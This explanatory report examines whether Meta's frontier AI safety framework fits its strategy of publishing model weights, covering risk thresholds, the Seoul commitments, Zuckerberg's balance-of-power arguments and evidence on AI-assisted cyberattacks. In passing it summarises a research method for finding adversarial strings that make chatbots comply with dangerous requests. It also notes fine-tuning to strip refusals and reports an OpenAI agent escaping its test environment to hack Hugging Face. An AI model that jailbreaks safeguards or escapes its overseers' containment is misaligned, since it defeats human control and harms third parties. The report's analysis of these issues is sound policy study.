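# Meta's Case That Its Frontier AI Framework Is Compatible with Open-Weight Release

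## What is Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and why did it have to deal with open weights?

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a policy on when an advanced AI model is too dangerous to develop or release. Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published it on 3 February 2025. The policy covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. It deals only with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible events, which Meta calls catastrophic outcomes. In 2025 Meta limited these to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

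Several AI developers have a policy of this kind, but Meta's is unusual because the company had built its AI strategy on giving models away. Anyone who accepted the licence could download its Llama language models, run them on their own machines and alter them, whereas OpenAI kept the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers and sold access. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, but Meta cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Its policy therefore had to set conditions under which Meta would not publish a model, while leaving publication as its normal practice. Meta rewrote the policy in April 2026, and by October 2026 it was citing a policy under a third name.

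### Model weights and what publishing them allows

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are close to random when training starts. The training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After many repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned. The program that uses them to produce text is short by comparison and often public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

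Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active at a time. The model is large, but two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of it. Users download the weights from public sites such as Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models, and can run the model at home.

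In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Users do not need the developer's permission for each use, and the developer does not see what they ask the model to do. Users can also train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model to make it better at reading clinical notes, and someone else might do so to remove its training to refuse dangerous requests.

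In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own products or through an API, an interface to which other companies' software sends requests. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can filter requests, suspend an account, or quickly change the model for all users.

Meta's own definitions are similar. In an appendix to the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to the 2025 policy, Meta defined open release as releasing weights externally for research or development, and closed release as wide availability in Meta products without open weights. It also listed more restricted deployments: use by Meta's staff alone, access for a few vetted outsiders, and trials on a small percentage of product users. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied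 the rewrite, mentions API access separately from closed models, but Meta holds the weights in both cases.

Meta often calls its open-weight releases "open source", a looser use of the term than programmers are used to. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable instructions needed to rebuild the program, and a licence that lets people use it for any purpose. Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and much of the training code, so outsiders can run, probe and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The licence may also restrict use. Entrepreneur reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted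 how people could use it. The licence for Muse Spark Open also has limited commercial terms, under which, in Meta's words, "many developers" can use the model for free.

The difference affects safety arguments as well as terminology. Some of the benefits that people credit to open-source software depend on outsiders being able to read how the program works, and they cannot read a list of 816 billion numbers that way. They can still learn a good deal by testing the model and examining what happens inside it as it runs.

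### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first developer tried it out that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

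Most of these policies work in roughly the same way. The developer names the harms it is worried about, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, and sets a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It then tests its models, ideally in a way that reveals their full abilities, and compares the results with the threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards to reduce misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or limits on access. Many of the policies also include a promise to stop if the safeguards are not good enough. The advantage of setting the rule in advance is that the company makes the hard decision before it has a finished product to sell.

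METR identified nine elements that recur across the policies and found all of them in Meta's except a timetable for when and how often to run evaluations. Meta was one of eight companies with conditions for halting a release and one of seven with conditions for halting development. METR also counted Meta as having capability thresholds, although Meta tied its limits to specified catastrophic outcomes and presented this as a different approach. These counts show only that a policy has a provision on a subject, not how strict the provision is, and METR noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

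One of the nine elements, securing model weights, fits awkwardly with open-weight release. Eleven of the twelve policies, including Meta's, had measures to stop unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. METR had found in its earlier study that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promised to protect the weights of their more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and an open-weight release gives everyone that ability. Because a company that plans to publish its weights can secure them only until release, its safety depends much more on the decision to release than it does at a company that keeps its weights private.

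### What Meta promised in Seoul

Meta wrote its policy partly because of a commitment it had made with other companies. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and four more companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

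Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The text groups the substance under three aims: managing risk, being accountable for doing so, and being open with outsiders about it. The paragraphs on risk matter most for Meta. Under them a company undertakes to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking into account foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work;
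- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it.

The last of these ends with the document's strongest promise, Meta's commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

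None of this rules out open weights. The security provisions apply to "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company can still publish the weights of a model it judges safe enough. A signatory could also define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or another relevant factor, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. Meta later used this latitude to base its thresholds on outcomes.

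The signatories could also change their approach later if they told the public and gave their reasons. Meta therefore did not breach what it had signed merely by rewriting its framework in 2026, and the list of changes it appended to the new version is the sort of public update that the Seoul text requires.

### A promise to withhold and a strategy of publishing

Two months after Seoul, Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". It came out alongside Llama 3.1, a model he described as better on cost and performance than closed models. Pigman (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, an explainer for the news agency AFP, called Zuckerberg an unexpected champion of open-source AI and noted that this position set Meta against OpenAI and Google. His motives were partly commercial. He wanted Meta's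 models to become the industry standard and thought this required them to be open "generation after generation". According to Entrepreneur, he also cited the constraints of Apple's platform as a major reason for promoting open source.

By the summer of 2024, Meta had told governments that it would hold back any model whose risks it could not bring below an intolerable level, and had told developers that they could count on downloadable models for the long run. The two statements are consistent as long as Meta's best models are well short of dangerous. But if each generation is more capable than the last, a company that keeps publishing its best models will eventually have to judge one that might pose an intolerable risk. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer such a model with tighter filters and monitor how people use it. Those safeguards are much weaker when a company releases the weights, and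 it must also consider what other people might modify the model to do.

Meta addressed both commitments in its 2025 framework, which tied the policy to the Seoul commitments at the outset and borrowed their definition of a frontier model almost word for word (Meta, 2025). The policy applied to "forthcoming" models, so it did not cover the Llama models already in circulation. Meta also stated that it intended "to continue to openly release models" in line with the policy's processes. The policy connects the two commitments by sorting models into three levels of risk and permitting release only at the lowest. Meta also wrote that it designs its evaluations around how it plans to release a model, including how others might enhance the model's capabilities, and this is where open weights most directly affect the testing.

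Meta presented its framework and open release as a natural combination. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the statement it issued with the framework, makes the economic and national-security case for open source before turning to the policy, then argues that openness also helps Meta anticipate risk, because outsiders test its models independently. Critics saw the framework more as a retreat. The Center for AI Policy, a US group that wanted binding safety evaluations by independent bodies, welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release as a "refreshing concession" after Meta's long publicity campaign for open-source AI. It added that the admission was not entirely voluntary, because Meta had already promised in Seoul to define intolerable risk, and that US law at the time did not require Meta to follow its own policy.

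Zuckerberg's letter of 2024 is by now a historical document. In July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing the risks of superintelligence, a term for AI far more capable than people. A year later the emphasis changed again: Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) covered Meta's announcement that it would focus on open-weight models. The policy changed over the same period, and Meta's documents use three names for it:

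- **3 February 2025:** the Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework), Meta's first safety framework, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.
- **7 April 2026:** the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (the April 2026 framework), which replaced it and added loss of control over AI systems as a third area of risk.
- **October 2026:** the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework (the October 2026 framework), which Meta cited on 15 October, without giving the policy's own date, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open.

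## How is open release supposed to make AI safer?

Meta has defended open release on many grounds, four of which bear on safety or security. In February 2025 the company wrote that outsiders can test a published model for themselves, that openness helps people understand and trust AI, and that free models spread competition and strengthen the United States. Zuckerberg went much further in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), arguing that AI will be safe only if everyone has powerful models, because then nobody can use one to dominate everybody else. These arguments vary considerably in strength. Several also support broad access to AI, which a company can provide without publishing weights.

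### Independent testing

A university group or a security firm does not need Meta's permission to test a published model, and Meta expects to learn from the results. In section 2.2 of the framework, Meta predicted that outside testing would also improve "the state of the art in risk evaluation more generally". Open release makes AI safer in this way only if outsiders find things they could not find through a chat window or an API, and somebody can act on the findings.

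Outside researchers have found such weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for strings of characters that make a chatbot comply when added to a dangerous request. Anyone can look for these strings by trial and error, but a researcher with the weights can calculate how changing a string is likely to affect the answer, which makes the search far more efficient. The group ran its search on Vicuna, a chatbot that other academics had built from Llama, and found strings that also worked on closed products such as ChatGPT. It told Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. Open weights had let researchers find a weakness in closed models, but attackers could run the same search.

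Researchers have also built safety tools from open models. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to judge whether a chatbot's answer fulfils a harmful request, and published the fine-tuned model so that other groups could score attacks and defences the same way. They could do this because they were free to fine-tune Llama 2 and share copies.

Much outside testing does not need weights, though. Lawfare described an independent safety evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The evaluators found Kimi competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks and weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. With weights, researchers can also look inside a model, fine-tune it to see what it can do once it stops refusing, and return to exactly the same version a year later. Meta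 has also made its hacking evaluation, CyberSecEval, open source, but any developer could do the same while keeping its models private.

A bigger problem is that Meta decides whether to publish a model before the public has seen it, so independent findings arrive when copies are already in circulation. Meta can use the findings to judge its next model better, and people can be warned about the current one. A closed developer that received the same findings could also repair or withdraw the faulty model.

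Outsiders cannot fully check Meta's verdicts either. Meta withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, and the full list of skills a model would need to carry them out, while it considered how to balance transparency with security. That is a sensible reason, but a researcher who shows that a Llama model is good at some task may still not know whether the task matters to Meta's decision.

### Transparency and trust

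Meta also wrote in Section 2.2 of the framework that an open approach makes it clearer how a model works, which can lead to better understanding of AI and more trust in it. It listed the weights, its research papers and its model cards (short documents on how a developer built and tested a model) as ways to provide this clarity.

Most of the explanation is in the papers and model cards, which a company can publish without releasing its weights. The weights mean nothing to most readers, but specialists can use them to check some of the company's claims. The best version of the argument is probably that people need not take Meta's word for a test score if somebody else can run the test on the same model.

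However, people can trust a dangerous system, and they will probably use it more if they do. Their trust is only useful if the company deserves it, and even some supporters of open models have doubts about Meta. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed open weights as a challenge to the influence of the leading closed developers. He also recalled that Facebook introduced user votes on some of its policies in 2009 and later dropped them, and he judged that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, had largely fallen short of expectations. The full headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) calls Zuckerberg "the last person you should trust to deliver it".

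Publishing a model's weights partly addresses this worry, since Meta cannot take back one that people have already downloaded. But it doesn't show whether Meta will apply its safety policy honestly to its next model. Zuckerberg has since given Meta's board the power to approve the release criteria, on the grounds that he should not be the only person deciding.

### Competition and national security

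The February 2025 statement is largely about economics. Meta wrote that open models level the playing field by giving people expensive technology for free, that the resulting competition improves tools, and that open-sourcing AI is "essential for cementing America's position" in innovation, economic growth and national security. Cheaper tools and more competition are benefits, but they do not make a catastrophic outcome less likely. Meta mentioned the benefits of its technology as something to consider in addition to catastrophic risk.

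The national security argument is closer to safety, and Zuckerberg explained it in Meta's August 2026 essay. He argued that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a rule that delayed American releases by a single month could let foreign models pull ahead. He expected open models to make up a large share of AI use worldwide and wanted the United States and its allies to lead there too. He opposed restricting foreign open models because that would leave people with worse AI and fewer companies in control of it. He thought falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific danger that arises along the way. But he allowed that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking extra time to reduce new risks may be safer.

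On catastrophic risk, Meta's argument is that withholding its model prevents little harm if a Chinese lab is going to publish an equally capable one anyway. The Kimi evaluation supports this up to a point. According to Lawfare, Kimi 2.5 came out in late January, about two months after Opus 4.5, and was competitive on structured hacking tasks but lagged at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers therefore had a free substitute for some skills but not for the more dangerous ones. Meta's argument is weakest for models that are ahead of everything else available, which are the models for which a safety framework matters most.

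Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down, but when an American company publishes weights, those labs get a finished model without needing the chips to train it. He also wants to protect distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Helping foreign labs in these ways may be worthwhile if it makes American models the world's standard, but it is hard to count it as a gain in security against rivals.

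Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, pointed out that these proposals fit Meta's commercial interests closely. Chip controls hold back the Chinese labs that compete with Meta's open models, and legal protection for distillation would let Meta learn from stronger American rivals. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The overlap with Meta's interests doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside Meta.

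### Safety as a balance of power

In a 2024 open letter, Zuckerberg argued that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He turned this idea into a general philosophy in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and developed it at length in the August essay.

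Many AI researchers hope to align a very powerful AI, that is, to make it reliably act in people's interests. Zuckerberg thinks no single system can do this for everyone, because people disagree about values and want incompatible things, so the system would have to favour some of them. Societies handle such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He thinks AI will be safe if it preserves that balance, which requires many people to have AI that works for them.

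He illustrated this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, the outcome would depend less than it does now on who could afford better representation. He concluded that the most dangerous scenario is for the leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

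This conclusion applies only to models that nobody outside the lab can use, since a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has the example's superintelligent lawyer as much as someone who downloads one. Meta's own plan also relies mostly on hosted access. Zuckerberg described personal agents with a free version for billions of people and an auction in which paying users bid for more computing power. To get from "everyone should have access" to "Meta should publish weights", he also needs the premise that whoever runs the service has power over its users.

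Some readers who favour decentralised AI pressed this point against Meta. According to an AI-assisted round-up by Shimabukuro (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed with the essay's goal but objected that a balance of power among the users of a system is not a balance of power over the system. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, making a similar objection. Lane agreed that people need open-source AI to protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking, but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used models designed by Meta, even fully open ones. Both objections strengthen the case for open weights, but they also suggest that several developers would need to release them and that Meta's hosted agents would not be enough.

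### Would everyone's systems become more secure?

Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example is a good test of the theory because there is now some evidence about it. He wrote in Meta's essay that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost any technical system, but that if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because widely deployed AI would help harden and update them. He compared this to open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can find the flaws and users can easily upgrade. He added that companies dealing with security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

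For the example to work, defenders have to find flaws as easily as attackers do and fix them before anyone exploits them. They also have to do this nearly everywhere, including in organisations with little money and old software.

The evidence that AI can help find security flaws is encouraging. The UK government used AI models to look for weaknesses across nine government organisations for a month, and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The models followed vulnerabilities from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do. Staff fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws found. Large software projects are also fixing flaws very quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National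 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. However, these gains come from access to capable AI, which an organisation can buy by the token without holding any weights.

Repairing systems is harder to automate than attacking them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post in which Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained why. An attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and automated tools do well when success is that clear, but defensive work often has no clear moment of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can cause the disruption the defender wanted to avoid, for instance by taking down the system staff use to connect to the network. A person therefore has to weigh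 each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can, and that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly supported his view. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that US policymakers were concerned about outages that seemed to come partly from mass patching of AI-discovered flaws. Kobie (2026) found in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security firms were short of staff and struggling to keep up with a rise in attacks that they attributed to AI, though other firms disagreed.

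Meanwhile, organisations have less time to fix security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two models could solve the hardest hacking exercise it had built. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The most direct evidence about open models came on 24 November 2026, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software, developed by security testers for defensive purposes, that lets an AI model probe a network step by step. They combined it with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

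According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. Loui also said that, with good software around it, even an easily accessible model like China's DeepSeek can become a powerful hacking tool. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI model only rudimentary instructions, and within ninety minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database.

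Several details in the NCSC's account favour Meta. Illegal resellers sell access to models through an API, so attackers would have had other options without open weights. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency judged the tools to have given typical attackers no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. Because the agency mentioned open models and resold access together, its account doesn't show how much of the rise in AI-driven attacks would have happened if nobody had published weights.

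But the same details fit poorly with the balance-of-power theory. If widespread access to AI leads people to harden their systems, known weaknesses with known remedies should be the first to disappear. The victims could have used the same cheap models to look for them, but the weaknesses remained. Organisations leave flaws unrepaired for reasons a better model does not fix, such as old equipment and staff shortages.

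The analogy with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC expects people to use frontier AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software because the code is public. Attackers can read that code as well as defenders can. Open-source software recovers from such flaws because its users want the corrected version, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

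Zuckerberg could still be right about the long run, since systems might end up safer after a bad period. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. The disagreement is then partly about how much damage to accept in the meantime, and a developer that publishes weights makes that choice for many people who have no say.

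For the short run, Zuckerberg relied on defenders having an advantage, not on equal access. He wrote that they "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", and expected them to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He proposed that labs give the government early versions of new models before training has finished, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. He also wanted labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI.

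A closed developer can do all of this. A developer that publishes weights can also give the government a head start, but after publication everyone else has the model too, and the developer can no longer see who is misusing it. The essay's practical advice on cybersecurity therefore fits closed or gradual release better than open-weight release.

### Biological weapons

Zuckerberg treated biological and chemical risk with more caution. The skills that help a scientist design a drug could also help someone design a harmful compound, and he acknowledged that there are few precedents for judging how likely this is. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wrote that labs should keep reducing the risk in their models, but that governments should concentrate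 on approving new treatments faster and on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy".

The point about physical materials is reasonable, since knowledge alone does not produce a weapon. But he proposed these controls as government reforms, so anyone who uses them to justify an open release now is relying on a protection that may not be in place.

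The balance of power does not work against pathogens the way it might against hacking. If one person releases a dangerous pathogen, it does not help much that a million others have an equally capable model. They can use it to design a vaccine or treatment, but somebody still has to test, manufacture and distribute it while people are falling ill. Newton raised this objection in Platformer, complaining that Zuckerberg never explained how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

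Waiting for examples also fits poorly with Meta's own framework. In 2025 Meta limited the framework to outcomes whose effects would be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy existed, and the first example of such an outcome may be the catastrophe itself.

### Keeping control of AI itself

The essay's last and most speculative risk is that humanity loses control of AI. Zuckerberg again proposes spreading power widely, with many agents that serve different people and several leading labs whose models have different values. He redefines alignment to match, calling an agent aligned if it shares its user's goals rather than its developer's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not hand over sensitive tasks to agents they do not trust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise these agents, developers will by then have solved alignment.

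This last step is weak, because people often adopt technology before they know what it does to them. Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned the assumption that broad access is inherently beneficial, citing Facebook's expansion. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as something everyone deserved, but Luyt considers Facebook the main beneficiary. United Nations investigators later documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. The comparison with social media is imperfect, but it shows that mass adoption is poor evidence that a product serves its users' interests.

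Zuckerberg also described how the balance could fail altogether. An AI that improves itself might find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. Publishing weights contributes little to this remedy, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone more computing capacity.

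Critics thought Zuckerberg had avoided the main problem. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, as Chan and Ortutay reported, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Newton objected that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who has power, when developers cannot yet reliably control the systems they are building. He noted that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who had asked the US government for a way to slow development. Yank-Jacobs (2026) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, in the magazine The Argument, that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called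 for "pacing" AI in September 2026 and that Zuckerberg did not.

In the Hugging Face incident that Zuckerberg cited, the attacker was an OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, according to Platformer. The danger came from a model used internally by a closed lab, the kind of lab he warned about, and defenders used open models to respond. But the agent had escaped the controls of a well-funded developer that was trying to contain it. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, anyone could have run it with no controls.

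## How did the 2025 framework decide whether a model could be released?

Meta wrote its 2025 framework to identify models it should not publish, whatever the general merits of open release. Meta would classify each frontier model as moderate, high or critical risk and release only the moderate-risk ones. Staff would predict a model's abilities before building it, test it and add safeguards during training, and then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

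The framework is not entirely clear about which models had to go through this procedure. In the introduction, Meta wrote that the policy covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the appendix it defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" them. The difference matters for a company that is not in the lead, because a model exactly as good as the best closed one would have to go through the whole procedure under the introduction's wording but would be exempt under the appendix's. When Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, it quoted only the narrower definition in its list of changes.

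### The outcomes Meta wanted to prevent

Meta began with the harms and worked back to what a model would have to do to bring them about. A catastrophic outcome had to meet four criteria to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta could trace a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one threat scenario on that path that testers could simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
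- **Net new:** with existing tools and resources, nobody could yet bring about the outcome as described, for instance at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could not avoid them because no feasible remedy existed.

The last of the four criteria excludes harms that build up slowly and that people can partly repair, however large they become. An attack that experts can already carry out is included only if AI would make it cheaper, bigger or possible for less skilled people, which is why most of Meta's outcomes or their scenarios specify the attacker's skill or costs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which compared twelve companies' policies, criticised Meta for not explaining why it had left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, automated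 AI research and loss of control. The criteria may explain some of these omissions, but Meta did not say which criterion each risk failed.

Six outcomes made the list:

- **Cyber 1:** an AI system breaks into a company-sized network that follows the best security practice, without human help at any stage.
- **Cyber 2:** an AI system finds critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before anyone can fix them.
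- **Cyber 3:** long, elaborate scams run at such a scale that they cause widespread economic damage.
- **Chemical and biological 1:** people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- **Chemical and biological 2:** highly skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones.
- **Chemical and biological 3:** highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

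Each outcome came with one or more threat scenarios and examples of enabling capabilities. The scenario for Cyber 2 involves flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find on average. The example of an enabling capability for Cyber 1 is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional can. In these exercises, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta stressed that none of the six outcomes reflected what its models could do at the time.

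### From forecast to uplift study

Before building a model, staff would compare their plans for it, including its expected abilities, uses and computing needs, with existing models from Meta and other developers. The most similar models formed a "reference class", which Meta used to track the new model's progress and decide which tests and safeguards it might need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar method in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If a new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than one the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is less risky, though this inference is only as reliable as the earlier judgement.

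Meta held periodic threat-modelling exercises, and would also run one in advance if it expected a model to go well beyond the current frontier. Its own experts, and sometimes outside specialists, looked for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios and then designed tests for them.

Meta began testing with the first checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. It called this an "absence validation test" because it was meant to show that the model lacked the skills a threat scenario would require. If the model performed too poorly on those skills, training could continue without slower and more expensive tests. Meta would typically test again near the end of training.

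Judging a model by these scenarios works if they cover steps that an attacker cannot avoid, and Meta described each scenario as an essential part of the path to the outcome. But it also called the scenarios "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome, and a sufficient route may be one of several. A model that doesn't help with that route could still help with another.

Meta's reasoning about the next stage has a similar gap. It wrote that if a model does not uniquely enable a scenario, that part of the path "is still a barrier". This is true only if nothing else can enable the scenario. If a rival publishes a model that can, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely, but the barrier is gone.

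Models with the relevant skills would undergo deeper tests, such as red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get harmful help from the model. Meta might also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group that can use existing resources. Meta defined these as including textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Testers could consider the planned form of release and whether an attacker would have the necessary money, computing power, restricted materials or laboratory.

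Finally, staff would assess the residual risk, the risk left once safeguards were in place. The research or product teams would review this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team would then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

### Three levels of risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes how a developer can set graded levels in proportion to how useful a model would be to someone pursuing a catastrophic outcome. Meta's levels worked like this:

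| Level | What Meta finds | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and release plan | Depends on the release plan |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario, but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Do not release; add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
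| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

Some readers thought only an extreme finding would block a release. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), treated "uniquely enable" as the test for Meta's thresholds in general, and complained that a model that helped with only one important step would not meet them. Meta is partly to blame for this reading, because it wrote in three sections that it defined its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also gives the phrase a central place in its short account of outcome-based thresholds.

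"Uniquely enable" governed only the decision to stop development. Significant uplift, such as making people much better at some of the key tasks, was enough to block a release. Meta repeated in its section on evaluation that it would not release a high-risk model externally, and METR quotes the "do not release" level as Meta's condition for halting deployment. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* also explains that Meta would withhold high-risk models, the less serious of the two kinds, until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

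The Center for AI Policy's complaint is still partly valid. Meta designed its first tests to check whether a model had all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, and a model that lacked one might not get deeper testing. Uplift studies were optional, so Meta could miss a model that gave substantial help with a single step. But if Meta found such help and judged it significant, the framework classified the model as high-risk.

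The group also asked whether a model would count as uniquely enabling a scenario if another model could do the same. Meta's glossary suggests not, since at the critical level the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The high level is similarly affected by the comparison with existing AI models. If an equally capable model is already available, a new one adds little, so it could count as moderate.

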